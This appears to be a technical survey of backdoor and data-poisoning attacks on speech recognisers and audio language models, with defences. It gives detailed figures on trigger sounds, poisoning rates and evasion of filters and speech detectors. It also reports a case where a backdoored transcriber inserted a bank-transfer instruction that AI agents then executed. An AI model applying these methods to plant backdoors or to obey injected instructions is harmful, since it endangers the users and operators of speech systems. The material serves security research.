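Each step has at least a 75% chance of working, yet the attack fails more often than it succeeds. If the model always output the target word, the overall chance of success would rise only to 48.6%. If the trigger arrived 90% of the time instead of 75%, it would rise to 57.7%. Improving the attack success rate on files from 97% to 99% therefore changes a real attacker's chance of success very little.

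The attacker can also play the trigger several times, although the collection's checks and the company's later training happen only once. If the lock contains the backdoor, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.67. Three independent attempts give an overall chance of 0.72 × (1 − 0.33³), or about 69%. More attempts cannot raise it above 72%, the chance that the lock contains the backdoor. In practice, attempts in the same noisy hallway tend to fail together, and each audible one gives people another chance to notice.

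Some of these factors have been measured. Krčo and colleagues trained a speech model to insert an instruction to transfer $5,000 whenever it transcribed the victim's speech. They then gave the transcripts to AI agents with access to a simulated bank. Whisper-medium inserted the instruction in 93.2% of the victim's recordings. When the transcript contained the instruction, Claude Opus made the transfer in 82.3% of cases and Claude Haiku in 47.9%. Krčo and colleagues warn that these two rates do not apply to all the victim's speech. Multiplying them by the insertion rate gives roughly 77% for Opus and 45% for Haiku across all the victim's recordings.

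The survival factor can be close to zero. The backdoor in Whisper-medium had worked more than half the time before Krčo and colleagues trained the model further on clean speech, as a developer might do to adapt it to a new task. Afterwards, it worked at most 2.3% of the time.

They also measured how well the attack works when the victim's speech is degraded. The backdoor that replaces the transcript with a fixed phrase worked on 90.2% of clean recordings, 83.5% with moderate echo, 81.4% with added noise and 53.2% after filtering to telephone bandwidth. The telephone figure is an average of three training runs with a standard deviation of 49 points. Three runs can vary that much around 53.2% only if the backdoor worked more than 95% of the time in one and less than 3% in another, so an attacker who trains only one model can't count on the average.

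When a trigger has to be played aloud, the attack success rate also depends on its loudness. Lan and colleagues played the optimised trigger from their FlowMur attack while people spoke to a command recogniser in a laboratory. The attack success rate was 58.0% with the trigger at 45 decibels, 81.5% at 55 decibels (about the level of conversation) and 94.1% at 65 decibels. Playing the trigger louder can make it more reliable, but people are then more likely to hear it.

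### Why rates from different papers are hard to compare

Attack success rates can differ widely even with the same kind of trigger on the same dataset, as they did for the whistles used by Xin and colleagues and by Lan and colleagues. They differ even more between papers that use different tasks.

Some of the difference comes from chance. Koffas and colleagues counted recordings of the target word in their test, while Lan and colleagues left them out. If K classes are equally common and recordings of the target always count as successes, a rate r on the whole test set corresponds to a rate s on the other classes, where

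s = (r − 1/K) ÷ (1 − 1/K)

With ten words, the correction lowers an attack success rate of 90% to 88.9% and one of 50% to 44.4%, so it hardly matters when the rate is high. With only two classes, it lowers 90% to 80% and 50% to zero.

Researchers also differ in what they count as a success. Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, made a speech language model transcribe any recording as "This is a malicious sentence" and counted only exact matches, which a model would practically never produce by accident. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in the Noise*, counted how often an audio language model answered a harmful request that it should have refused. Some models answer such requests without any trigger, so the rate means little unless we also know how often the model does that.

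| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Expected without a backdoor | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koffas and colleagues | Target word, in any recording | About 10% with ten words, 3% with thirty | A few training clips, their labels and the sampling rate |
| Lan and colleagues | Target word, in recordings of other words | Close to zero | Training recordings of the target word |
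| Krčo and colleagues, fixed phrase | Exact phrase | Zero | Further training of a finished model |
| Fortier and colleagues, transcription | Exact sentence | Practically zero | 5% of the training data, with false labels |
| Lin and colleagues | Answer to a harmful request | Share of such requests the model answers anyway | Part of the training data, with false responses |
| Yun and colleagues, transcription | Word error rate | 14.4% with a siren playing | Further training of a published foundation model |

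Most of these experiments used audio files. When researchers also played the trigger through a loudspeaker, the attack success rate usually fell, although Shi and colleagues reported an average above 99% both with files and through a loudspeaker. Koffas and colleagues' ultrasonic tone worked in a silent room but failed when somebody spoke, so the success rate on files alone would have been a poor guide to how the attack worked in practice.

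Differences in the attackers' powers are the hardest to correct for. An attacker who controls the whole training process can be expected to reach a 99% success rate, but the same rate would be much more worrying from someone who can only alter recordings of one word. Lan and colleagues designed FlowMur, which uses a substitute model, for that weaker attacker. In one test, the attacker's extra recordings covered only five words, and the victim's model recognised thirty different words, including the target. The attack still succeeded 99.74% of the time.

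However, Lan and colleagues took the attacker's extra recordings from Speech Commands too, so both sets had been collected and processed in the same way. Speech gathered elsewhere would differ in microphones, accents and background noise, and the attacker's substitute model might then be a worse guide to the victim's model.

A high reported success rate can also come from a favourable case. Krčo and colleagues got their 90.2% with Judi Dench's voice, but the same method on the same model averaged between 49.9% and 67.7% with the voices of four other actors.

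### FAB, an attack on models that others will adapt

FAB, an attack by Yun and colleagues on acoustic foundation models, needs neither the original training data nor knowledge of what the next developer will use the altered model for.

Yun and colleagues attacked two models, HuBERT and WavLM, that first learn from speech without transcripts. An algorithm sorts short stretches of sound into clusters, and the model learns to predict which cluster each hidden stretch belongs to. Publishers often keep the cluster definitions private. Yun and colleagues made their own by clustering the published model's outputs. They then used these clusters to label about 115 hours of other speech. Retraining on these labels kept the model useful on ordinary recordings.

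The four triggers tested were a siren, a flute, an oboe and a barking dog. The table gives HuBERT's results with the siren on all nine tasks. Lower is better for error rates, and higher is better for accuracy and BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Task | Clean model, no siren | Clean model, siren | Backdoored model, no siren | Backdoored model, siren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
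| Transcription (word error rate, %) | 11.4 | 14.4 | 11.4 | 98.4 |
| Phoneme recognition (error rate, %) | 5.6 | 8.2 | 5.4 | 99.8 |
| Speaker verification (equal error rate, %) | 5.8 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 31.3 |
| Working out who speaks when (error rate, %) | 6.3 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 25.3 |
| Speaker identification (accuracy, %) | 81.9 | 79.1 | 76.9 | 0.7 |
| Keyword recognition (accuracy, %) | 95.7 | 93.3 | 94.3 | 28.0 |
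| Intent classification (accuracy, %) | 98.1 | 95.5 | 98.2 | 6.6 |
| Emotion recognition (accuracy, %) | 62.0 | 61.2 | 61.3 | 34.7 |
| Speech translation (BLEU) | 15.9 | 14.2 | 15.9 | 0.9 |

The siren alone did little harm to a clean model, so the backdoor caused nearly all the damage. Transcription and speaker identification became useless, but the model still recognised more than a quarter of the keywords. Even when no siren was playing, the backdoor lowered speaker identification accuracy by five points. The drop was almost twelve points when Yun and colleagues used the bark as the trigger. A developer who compared the copy with the original on that task could have noticed the drop.

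The other sounds worked about as well on transcription, with word error rates from 96.0% for the bark to 99.7% for the flute. On speaker verification, the siren was the strongest, with an equal error rate of 31.3%, compared with 15.6% to 19.1% for the others. WavLM had a word error rate of 98.7% with the siren.

The attack by Yun and colleagues depended heavily on which layer they targeted and how much speech they used for retraining. They forced the features for recordings with the trigger towards a fixed list of numbers in the fourth of HuBERT's twelve transformer layers. When they used the last layer instead, transcription still collapsed, but speaker identification was 74.3% accurate with the siren playing. Many tasks draw on features from all the layers, and the earlier layers' features had stayed useful. With half of the 115 hours of retraining speech, the word error rate under attack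 was 81.6%, and with a quarter it was only 25.4%.

#### Played in a room, and played more quietly

Yun and colleagues tested the backdoor over the air with 204 speech recordings. With audio files, the backdoored model had a word error rate of 99.9% and the clean model 13.8%, a gap of 86 points. When separate loudspeakers played the speech and the siren, the rates were 82.7% and 24.8%, a gap of 58 points, so about two thirds of the backdoor's effect remained after playback. The over-the-air test covered only transcription, one of the nine tasks.

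An attacker in a real room can't fully control how loud the siren is relative to the voice. The main experiments used a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, with speech as the signal and the siren as the noise. At 20 decibels, which means a siren with a tenth of the power, the word error rate fell from 98.4% to 53.7%. But when Yun and colleagues also used the quieter siren during retraining, the rate at 20 decibels was 93.4%. An attacker who expects to be far from the microphone can therefore prepare for it, at least for transcription. The attack weakened more on other tasks. Even with the matching retraining, accuracy in keyword recognition rose from 28.0% to 47.4%, and the equal error rate in speaker verification fell from 31.3% to 15.5%.

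#### Two sounds in the right order

A backdoor that responds to any siren could activate whenever an ambulance passes. The beep-then-bark trigger of Yun and colleagues avoids this but has a somewhat weaker effect than the siren. When a two-part trigger is played in a room, both sounds also have to reach the model in recognisable form. If each had an independent 85% chance of doing so, both would arrive only 72% of the time. Yun and colleagues tested the pair in audio files, so how well it works over the air is still unknown.

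### Any wrong answer, or a chosen one

FAB is an untargeted attack, meaning it makes the model's output worse but does not let the attacker choose it. An untargeted attack is a weaker result than a targeted attack with the same success rate, because it can succeed with many different wrong outputs, while a targeted attack must produce the one the attacker wants.

A model that picks one of ten words at random whenever the trigger plays is wrong 90% of the time, which looks like a very successful untargeted attack. As a targeted attack it would score 10%, the same as a model with no backdoor on a test set that includes the target word. In the keyword task above, the backdoored HuBERT model was wrong on 72% of recordings with the siren. If those mistakes were spread evenly across the nine wrong words, each would come up only 8% of the time.

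The mistakes may not be spread that evenly. Because the siren makes the features nearly constant, a keyword model built on them may keep giving the same answer. The attacker could learn which one by testing a copy of the victim's product, but could not choose it beforehand. For speaker verification, the direction of the error matters even more. The equal error rate is measured at the threshold where the system accepts strangers as often as it rejects the owner, so it does not show whether a siren would let an intruder in or lock the owner out at the threshold a real product uses.

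FAB is therefore of little use to an attacker who wants to open a door or move money, but it is enough for a saboteur who wants a transcription service to fail at a chosen moment. Users will probably notice the failure. A targeted attack can be much harder to notice, because a transcript with one added instruction looks normal to anyone who doesn't read it closely.

An attacker who doesn't know the later task has good reason to accept the weaker goal. But FAB's 98.4% and FlowMur's 99.83% measure success at different goals, so the higher figure alone doesn't show that FlowMur is the stronger attack.

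### Beyond one-second keywords

Much of the evidence on audio triggers comes from models that classify a one-second clip as one of ten or thirty words. In 2023, Lan and colleagues expected their attack to be of limited use against systems that transcribe whole sentences, because those systems are more complicated and take far more computing power to backdoor.

Their tests on longer recordings gave mixed results. With spoken commands of two to four seconds, such as "put on the music", the optimised trigger had an attack success rate of 89.05%, about eleven points lower than on single words. A whistle reached 43.59% when placed at random positions and 9.19% at a fixed position. On a model that identified ten speakers from recordings of three seconds or more, the optimised trigger reached 98.20%. Longer audio does not by itself stop such attacks, but these models all chose from a short list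 of answers.

#### A click has to become typing

Fortier and colleagues have since attacked a model that writes out whole sentences. Like the audio language models described earlier, it has an encoder, a connector (another name for the projector) and a language model, here with 1.1 billion adjustable weights. The trigger was a 220-millisecond click of a typewriter key, about as loud as the speech.

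With WavLM as the encoder, the model produced the attacker's sentence for 99.2% of recordings. In separate attacks, it gave the attacker's chosen emotion 93.7% of the time, chosen gender 94.4% and chosen age 94.2%. Results differed with other encoders, and with wav2vec 2.0 the rate for age was only 51.8%.

A single click was enough to attack emotion, gender and age recognition, but for transcription Fortier and colleagues had to repeat it every 0.75 to 1.5 seconds throughout the recording. A keyword model gives one answer for the whole clip, so a brief sound can decide it. A transcription model produces words as the recording proceeds, and a click near the start has little influence on words several seconds later. When the researchers repeated the click in the emotion attack, the success rate fell by about ten points, perhaps because the model treated the clicks as noise. An attacker who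 wants to change a transcript needs a longer or repeated trigger, which people nearby have more time to notice.

#### Which part carries the backdoor

Fortier and colleagues then exposed the parts of the model to poisoned data separately. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

| Parts exposed to poisoned data | Transcription | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 99.2 | 93.7 |
| Encoder only | 95.9 | 90.1 |
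| Connector only | 59.0 | 85.3 |
| Language model only | 0.0 | 57.1 |
| Encoder, then reused with clean training of the rest | 0.0 | 63.5 |
| Connector, then reused with clean training of the rest | 0.0 | 19.1 |
| Language model, then reused with clean training of the rest | 0.0 | 17.2 |

The encoder can make the backdoor work almost by itself, which makes sense because it determines what information about the sound the other parts receive. Keeping any one of the three parts clean was not enough to stop the attack, which still succeeded 84.0% to 98.7% of the time when the other two learned from poisoned data.

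Reuse is the more realistic danger, since developers often build speech language models from parts others have published, but the results for it are more reassuring. A poisoned encoder in an otherwise clean model changed the emotion in 63.5% of cases but never produced the attacker's sentence, and the attacks on gender and age also failed. The 19.1% and 17.2% success rates for emotion are close to the 16.7% expected from guessing among six emotions, so they may not be due to a backdoor.

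Fortier and colleagues compared the features of each recording with and without the click. In the transcription attack, the two versions had very different features after the poisoned encoder, but almost identical ones after the cleanly trained connector. In the emotion attack, part of the difference remained after the connector. The researchers suspect that clean training easily corrects a false transcript because such a transcript contradicts the recording, whereas a false emotion is often plausible.

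FAB also relies on a poisoned encoder that someone else reuses, and it did ruin transcription. One likely reason is that FAB, which is untargeted, removes information about the speech that later parts of the model can't restore, while the targeted backdoor adds a signal that they can learn to ignore. Untargeted backdoors may therefore be more durable than targeted ones when a developer reuses only the encoder, though nobody has compared the two under the same conditions.

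#### Speed, emotion, noise, accent and volume

Lin and colleagues attacked three audio language models, Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, by training them to refuse harmful spoken requests unless the recording had a particular acoustic property. They built a dataset of 2,000 harmful requests covering nine kinds of risk and poisoned 5% of the training split, at most 100 examples.

Changing the speed or emotion of the speech made all three models answer every harmful request. On average, adding background noise worked in 88.7% of cases and changing the accent in 51.1%, but results varied widely between models. Changing the accent worked in 34.3% of cases on Qwen2-Audio and 78.2% on MiniCPM-o. Changing the volume worked in only 4.9%. Making a recording louder multiplies every sample by the same number, which leaves the pattern of the sound unchanged, so it probably has little effect on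 a model that has learned to process both quiet and loud speech.

To show the trigger's effect, these rates have to be compared with how often the models answer the same requests without it. On AdvBench, an established set of harmful requests, the models answered 53.0% of requests spoken in the changed accent. They refused only 54.7% without the trigger, so they may have answered as many as 45.3% anyway, and the accent added perhaps eight points. On another set, MaliciousInstruct, they answered 8.0% of requests with the accent and failed to refuse 19.3% without it. The accent backdoor worked on requests like those in training but hardly carried over to others. The backdoors triggered by speed, emotion and noise did carry over, with average success rates of at least 90% on all three outside sets.

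In this attack, the person who wants the harmful answer can be the one speaking. They then don't have to get a sound to someone else's microphone or hide it from people in the room, so the trigger is much more likely to reach the model than in the lock example. The attacker still has to get the poisoned examples into the training data.

Whether a trigger works on a large model also depends on how the model represents sound. Luo and colleagues point out that models that convert audio into a limited set of tokens may lose acoustic detail, while those that keep continuous features preserve more of the voice and give attackers more to exploit. A faint trigger that a small network easily detects in MFCCs might not survive conversion to tokens.

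Size alone does not seem to protect a model. With the same target voice, Krčo and colleagues' attack succeeded on 90.2% of recordings with Whisper-medium and 99.5% with Whisper-large. It succeeded on 77.4% with the smaller version of Qwen2.5-Omni and 92.4% with the larger. The backdoor was also less selective in Whisper-large, where it activated on 7.2% of recordings from the speakers who sounded most like the target, compared with 2.8% in Whisper-medium.

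## Filters and speech detection before the model

A trigger that works in a test file may never reach the model in a finished product, because other software usually processes the recording first. That software may remove high frequencies, lower the sampling rate, reduce noise, cancel echoes, compress the audio or cut out the parts without speech. Engineers add these steps to improve recognition or save bandwidth, but some also block triggers.

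Filters, noise suppression and voice activity detection all work by turning down parts of the sound. If S is the speech at a particular time and frequency, and D is the trigger there, the model receives

g × (S + D)

where the gain g runs from 0 (remove) to 1 (keep). In a low-pass filter, g depends only on frequency. In voice activity detection it depends only on time, and in noise suppression on both. Because the gain applies to the sum, none of these steps can remove the trigger at a given time and frequency without removing the speech there too. They work best on triggers that sit where there is no speech, such as at very high frequencies or in pauses.

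The table shows how each step should affect the triggers described so far. "Expected" marks an effect inferred from how the step works, without a test on a backdoored model.

| Step | Should stop | Should let through | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filter at 8 kHz, or resampling to 16 kHz | Ultrasonic tone recorded as it is | Everyday sounds, mimicry triggers, ultrasound shifted by the microphone, below-noise triggers | Measured for the tone |
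| Noise suppression | Steady sounds such as rain, and sounds in gaps in the speech | Quiet sounds under a loud voice, changes to the voice | Measured for one learned mask; otherwise expected |
| Echo cancellation | Triggers that the device itself plays | Triggers from any other source | Expected |
| Lossy compression | Ultrasonic tone, some below-noise triggers | Everyday sounds | Expected |
| Voice activity detection | Sounds before or after speech | Sounds during speech, changes to the voice | Measured for sounds beside speech; expected for sounds beneath it |

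### Low-pass filters and resampling

A low-pass filter removes everything above a chosen frequency. A recogniser built for audio sampled at 16 kHz uses nothing above 8 kHz, so a filter set at that point removes a 21 kHz tone completely without reducing its accuracy. Resampling to 16 kHz does the same, provided the software filters the recording first so that the tone can't fold down into the audible range.

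The best measurement comes from Xin and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that the ultrasonic trigger failed almost completely on speech commands sampled at 16 kHz. According to Bartolini and colleagues, Liu and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that a low-pass filter makes ultrasonic triggers harmless. Koffas and colleagues expected a filter to defeat their tone but did not test one. They noted that a software filter takes computing time, which a device with strict timing may not have, and that a hardware filter would remove frequencies needed for tasks such as classifying music.

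In 2022, Cai and colleagues compared their pitch trigger with an ultrasonic one, using a sampling rate of 40 kHz because the ultrasonic trigger would have failed at lower rates. If they used the same 21 kHz tone, 40 kHz was still slightly too low, and the tone would have folded down to 19 kHz, which most adults can't hear.

Once a microphone has shifted ultrasound down to speech frequencies, a digital filter can't remove it without also removing much of the speech. The defence has to act before the software receives the signal, by keeping the ultrasound out of the microphone or reducing the distortion in its amplifier.

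Everyday sounds and mimicry triggers also share their frequencies with speech. In 2023, Lan and colleagues found that audio filters had only a limited effect on their optimised trigger.

#### Protection by accident

Koffas and colleagues (2022) named Google's and Microsoft's speech services as accepting high sampling rates, but such a service may still lower the sampling rate of a 44.1 kHz file before the model receives it. Whisper works at 16 kHz by default. In *GDBack*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) also converted all recordings to 16 kHz for their speaker identification tests. Converting audio to 16 kHz properly removes a 21 kHz tone, even if the conversion isn't meant as a defence. Systems remain at risk if they keep high frequencies, either because the task needs them or because nobody removed them.

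#### Filtering more aggressively

Lowering the filter's cutoff might catch more triggers. Xiong and colleagues tested this on a trigger that delays some frequencies in the speech more than others but leaves the strength of each unchanged. They backdoored three speaker identification models, then either removed everything above 3.4 kHz from the recordings or resampled them to 8 kHz, which removes everything above 4 kHz. Each cell gives the benign accuracy, then the attack success rate, in percent.

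| Processing | ECAPA-TDNN | x-vector | RawNet3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 / 99.7 | 99.6 / 98.7 | 99.3 / 94.9 |
| Low-pass filter at 3.4 kHz | 13.6 / 98.9 | 13.4 / 96.8 | 94.1 / 98.2 |
| Resampling to 8 kHz | 10.3 / 91.8 | 10.0 / 78.4 | 55.6 / 96.7 |

The low-pass filter made two of the models almost useless to honest users and barely affected the attack. However, the high attack success rates on those two models are hard to interpret, because a model with 13% accuracy is wrong about most recordings, and Xiong and colleagues do not report how often filtered recordings without the trigger also received the target label. RawNet3 is better evidence because it stayed 94.1% accurate with the filter while the attack success rate was 98.2%.

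The trigger survives the filter even though it is strongest at 4 kHz. According to the formula Xiong and colleagues give, it delays sound by about 12 milliseconds at 4 kHz and about 0.1 milliseconds at the lowest frequencies. The delay is still about 2 milliseconds at 3.4 kHz, so the filter leaves part of the pattern in place.

Much of the lost accuracy probably comes from running models trained on unfiltered speech on filtered speech. A developer who filtered the training data in the same way would probably lose less accuracy, but the model could then learn whatever part of the trigger passes through the filter. This would not happen with the 21 kHz tone, because an 8 kHz filter removes it completely.

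### Noise suppression

Ordinary noise suppression estimates the background noise from pauses in speech and turns down the sound at times and frequencies where that noise dominates. It should weaken rain, which hardly changes over a second, more than a whistle or a bark, which starts suddenly. Devices differ in how much suppression they apply, so a developer who wants to rely on it has to test the whole chain from microphone to model.

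Xin and Lv measured a more specialised version in 2024. They divided each recording into small cells of time and frequency. Using 100 poisoned recordings, they trained a neural network to keep a cell if the speech in it had more energy than the trigger, and otherwise to set it to zero. The table gives their results, in percent, for a convolutional network on ten command words.

| Trigger | Attack success rate, before and after masking | Words recognised after masking, trigger present | Benign accuracy, before and after masking |
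|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday sound, such as a whistle | 98.8 → 4.1 | 87.0 | 97.0 → 86.4 |
| Random noise | 99.3 → 2.3 | 61.1 | 96.9 → 60.4 |
| 6 kHz tone | 99.1 → 2.7 | 94.1 | 97.2 → 93.9 |

The mask stopped all three attacks, but it damaged speech more when the trigger overlapped more with the voice. It could remove a tone, which occupies a narrow band, and leave most of the voice, but removing random noise, which covers every frequency, destroyed much of the speech. Xin and Lv meant to mask only recordings that a detector had already flagged, so honest users would lose accuracy only after a false alarm.

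Calculating the correct masks required clean counterparts of the poisoned recordings, which a real defender may not have. The paper also calls the 6 kHz tone ultrasonic, although people can easily hear it, so the experiment did not test ultrasound.

Even a perfect mask of this kind lets some triggers through. If the speech in a cell has an energy of 10 and the trigger an energy of 1, the mask keeps the whole cell, including the trigger. A trigger that is always weaker than the voice would be removed only in the gaps in the speech. Xin and Lv also tried a softer mask, which turns each cell down in proportion to the trigger's share of the energy. It preserved more of the speech but did not improve recognition, because the backdoored model still responded to what remained of the trigger.

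This is especially a problem with below-noise triggers, which are weak everywhere. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that their trigger got past defences based on audio processing. A later survey, *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025), describes a defence for speaker recognition that combines speech enhancement, which cleans the audio, with pruning.

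### Echo cancellation and compression

A smart speaker has to recognise commands while it plays music. Since it has the music as data, it can estimate how the music will sound at its microphone and subtract the estimate from the recording. This should also weaken a trigger hidden in a song or advertisement that the same device is playing, but not a trigger from a siren, a bird or another loudspeaker, because the device has no copy of those sounds to subtract. None of the backdoor experiments described so far measured this effect.

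MP3, a lossy format, makes audio files smaller by using a model of human hearing to discard detail that people are unlikely to hear. As *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020) explains, this might remove the inaudible part of an attack. That study was about adversarial examples, but the same reasoning applies to an ultrasonic tone and to a trigger hidden under background noise. A birdsong trigger should survive, since MP3 is designed to preserve sounds that people can hear.

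Light processing seems to break some triggers. Wang and colleagues found that certain backdoors stop working after small distortions that leave the speech intact, and they use this fragility to detect attacks. However, some processing can help an attacker. Xiong and colleagues list a 2025 attack in which compression itself is the trigger, so a developer who compressed every recording as a precaution could activate such a backdoor every time.

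### Turning sounds into commands for a robot

Voice activity detection has been tested in the most detail, in a 2024 study by Bartolini and colleagues. In their scenario, a laboratory wants a robotic vehicle to obey spoken instructions. It downloads a set of recordings to fine-tune Whisper, unaware that the publisher has poisoned the recordings.

Seven people each recorded 100 instructions, from "stop" to requests to carry objects between named robots. Bartolini and colleagues used 560 of the 700 recordings for training. They added copies with industrial or laboratory noise and some clips of noise alone, which brought the total to 1,700. The extra noise would make the dataset more useful, and so more attractive to download. They fine-tuned Whisper Tiny, which has 39 million weights.

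Bartolini and colleagues linked each trigger sound to a whole phrase, such as "move forward and stop", whereas most earlier attacks had linked a sound to one word from a short list. They attached the sound to the beginning or end of a recording and added the phrase to its transcript. The triggers were a finger snap, a car horn, a hydraulic lift and a forklift's reversing alarm with either two or three beeps. They used eight to twelve recordings of each trigger, so the model could not rely on a single waveform. However, they do not describe separate trigger recordings for testing, and the model may have done less well with a horn that was not in its training data.

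The experiments covered every combination of five triggers, five phrases and four poisoning rates from 0.5% to 5%, with five models trained for each combination, or 500 in total. At the 5% rate, or about 85 poisoned recordings, every sound had an average attack success rate of around 90% when it came before or after speech. All the sounds except the hydraulic lift also worked about as well when nobody was speaking.

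Longer phrases were not consistently harder to plant. With the hydraulic lift, the longest phrase worked about 17.5 percentage points better than the shortest. The word error rate on clean speech changed by less than half a percentage point.

### Cutting the sounds out again

Bartolini and colleagues then put Silero, a widely available voice activity detector, in front of the poisoned models. Silero divides a recording into chunks of 32 or 64 milliseconds and scores each on how likely it is to contain speech. The defence discards the chunks that score below a threshold, joins the rest and passes the result to Whisper.

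They tested thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. They found that turning the recording down first lowered the scores of non-speech sounds but hardly changed those of speech, so they tried three volume settings and restored the original volume afterwards. These tests used one phrase per trigger and a poisoning rate of 2%.

| Trigger | Phrase | Alone, before speech or in industrial noise | After speech or over background talk |
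|---|---|---|---|
| Finger snap | "Reboot" | Nearly eliminated | Nearly eliminated |
| Hydraulic lift | "Move forward and stop" | Nearly eliminated | Nearly eliminated |
| Car horn | "Shut down" | Larger reduction | Smaller reduction; about 90% to 60% in the worst case |
| Reversing alarm, two beeps | "Turn left" | Larger reduction | Smaller reduction |
| Reversing alarm, three beeps | "Hey RV, stop" | Larger reduction | Smaller reduction |

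A higher threshold lowered the attack success rate in every test. Turning the volume down usually lowered it too, but when the trigger was a finger snap after speech, the rate rose as the volume fell. Bartolini and colleagues could not explain this, but even in that case the defence was much better than none. A horn and an alarm may be harder to remove than a snap because they have a steady pitch, as vowels do.

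The detector also discards some speech, which raised the word error rate from 1% without the defence to 9.5% with the most damaging settings. Bartolini and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.7, a volume factor of 0.5 and the shorter chunks. These settings stopped most of the attacks and gave a word error rate of 4%. A volume factor of 0.3 gave slightly more protection but raised the word error rate to 5%.

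The difference between 1% and 4% is large for someone giving a robot instructions. If errors were independent, a ten-word command would contain at least one mistake about 10% of the time without the defence and 34% of the time with it. Both figures might be higher for new users, because the test recordings came from the same seven people reading the same 100 phrases. Silero did not make the system too slow, since processing a recording still took much less time than playing it.

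All of these tests used audio files. In a real workshop, echoes would blur the boundary between a command and the horn after it, which could make the horn harder to cut out.

### Beside speech and beneath it

A voice activity detector keeps or discards each moment of sound as a whole. It can cut out a horn that sounds after the command, but it can't remove one that sounds during the command without also removing the words spoken at that moment.

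If it rains throughout a one-second clip and the spoken word lasts 0.6 seconds, a perfect speech detector removes the 0.4 seconds of rain around the word but keeps the 0.6 seconds beneath the word. That could easily be enough, since Xin and colleagues' attack usually worked with only a tenth of a second of rain. Bartolini and colleagues did not test a trigger beneath the command itself. In their closest test, the trigger played over unintelligible background talk, and the defence was weaker against the horn and the alarms.

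Triggers that come right after speech are also hard to filter out, because Silero's score for each chunk depends partly on the chunks before it. Bartolini and colleagues suspect that a long sentence keeps the score high briefly after the speaker stops. A 0.7-second horn fills about 22 of the shorter chunks, and if the first five pass as speech, Whisper still receives 0.16 seconds of horn. A horn before the sentence has no preceding speech to raise its score, which fits the better filtering results there.

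Voice activity detection is designed to keep speech, so it should offer no protection when the trigger is a raised pitch, a converted voice or the victim's own voice.

### Silence as a trigger

An attack called PaddingBack uses a pause as its trigger, although a pause would seem to be the easiest thing for a speech detector to remove. In *Breaking Speaker Recognition with PaddingBack*, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2023) added 600 samples of silence, less than 0.04 seconds, to the end of recordings. In another version, they filled the same space with repeated speech from the recording. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate was 98.8% to 99.9% on two speaker recognition models and two datasets, and benign accuracy fell by less than one point.

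Ye and colleagues report that two voice activity detectors, one of them Silero, failed to identify the added material. This evidence is limited because they show the detectors' output for only two utterances and do not report an attack success rate after a detector has trimmed the recordings.

Bartolini and colleagues object that the PaddingBack paper does not mention tuning the detectors. It reports no experiments with the silence threshold, chunk size or volume, so they assume that Ye and colleagues used the default settings. Their own results show that these settings matter, and they conclude that PaddingBack is no reason to give up on voice activity detection.

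The objection is fair, but tuning the detector may not be enough. The silence is barely longer than one of Silero's shorter chunks. A detector that keeps a small margin after each word to avoid cutting off the final consonant could keep all of the silence, and removing that margin would damage ordinary speech. A better test would trim the end of every recording, in training and in use, and then measure the attack success rate.

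Cutting every recording to a standard length may also weaken PaddingBack. In 2026, Xiong and colleagues repeated the attack with 5% of the training data poisoned and the length of each recording unchanged. The success rate ranged from 25.6% to 83.0% across three models and two datasets, lower than in the original experiments. The lower poisoning rate may explain some of the drop, but Ye and colleagues had found that the rate made little difference above a certain point. The original models may have been responding partly to the extra length, and a standard length would remove that part of the trigger.

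PaddingBack also needs access to the audio file. A loudspeaker can't add silence to a room because background noise fills every pause. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that an over-the-air attack would need further training.

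## Detecting poisoned inputs and repairing the model

Filters and speech detectors alter every recording, whether or not it contains a trigger. Other defences try to find or remove the backdoor itself, and can act on the training data, the finished model, or each recording while the model is in use. The choice depends on what the defender can access. Someone who rents a speech service, for example, can only send it recordings and read the answers.

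### Searching the training data

A genuine recording of "left" and a poisoned one have the same label, but a backdoored model relies on the word in the first and the trigger in the second. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which describes a software library of attacks and defences, explains how activation clustering exploits this difference. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, records the activations of its last hidden layer for every clip, reduces them to a few dimensions, and then clusters the clips under each label. If a label's clips form two distinct clusters, some of them may be poisoned. A related method, spectral signatures, finds the direction in which the internal features of a label's clips vary most. It scores each clip by its distance from the average along that direction, and the defender removes the clips with the highest scores.

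Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* that both methods, which had worked against patches on images, failed on speech commands. For the attack, they mixed a quiet clap into a tenth of the recordings in a class of miscellaneous words and relabelled those recordings "left", which produced 5,407 poisoned clips in a training set of about 85,500.

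| Defence | Poisoned clips removed (%) | Genuine clips removed (%) | Attack success rate afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 99.75 |
| Random removal | 29.78 | 30.04 | 99.51 |
| Activation clustering | 4.23 | 24.39 | 99.26 |
| Spectral signatures | 70.27 | 43.29 | 99.51 |
| Clustering without labels | 99.72 | 5.50 | 0.25 |

Activation clustering removed fewer poisoned clips than random removal did. Spectral signatures removed most of them but left about 1,600, and a few dozen were enough for the attack. Thebaud and colleagues suggest that the two methods fail when so many clips are poisoned, or when the trigger is a quiet sound added on top of speech. The first explanation is consistent with the data, since only 3,577 of the clips labelled "left" were genuine and about 60% were poisoned. Both methods normally treat the unusual clips as the poisoned ones, but here the genuine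 clips were the minority.

The method in the last row is their own. They trained a network on the recordings without using any labels, so false labels could not affect it. They then sorted its internal features into 1,000 clusters and kept only the clips whose label was the most common in their cluster. A poisoned recording of "house" labelled "left" still sounds like other recordings of "house", most of which are labelled correctly, so its label is in the minority and the clip is removed. A second round of clustering, guided by the labels kept in the first, reduced the number of genuine clips lost.

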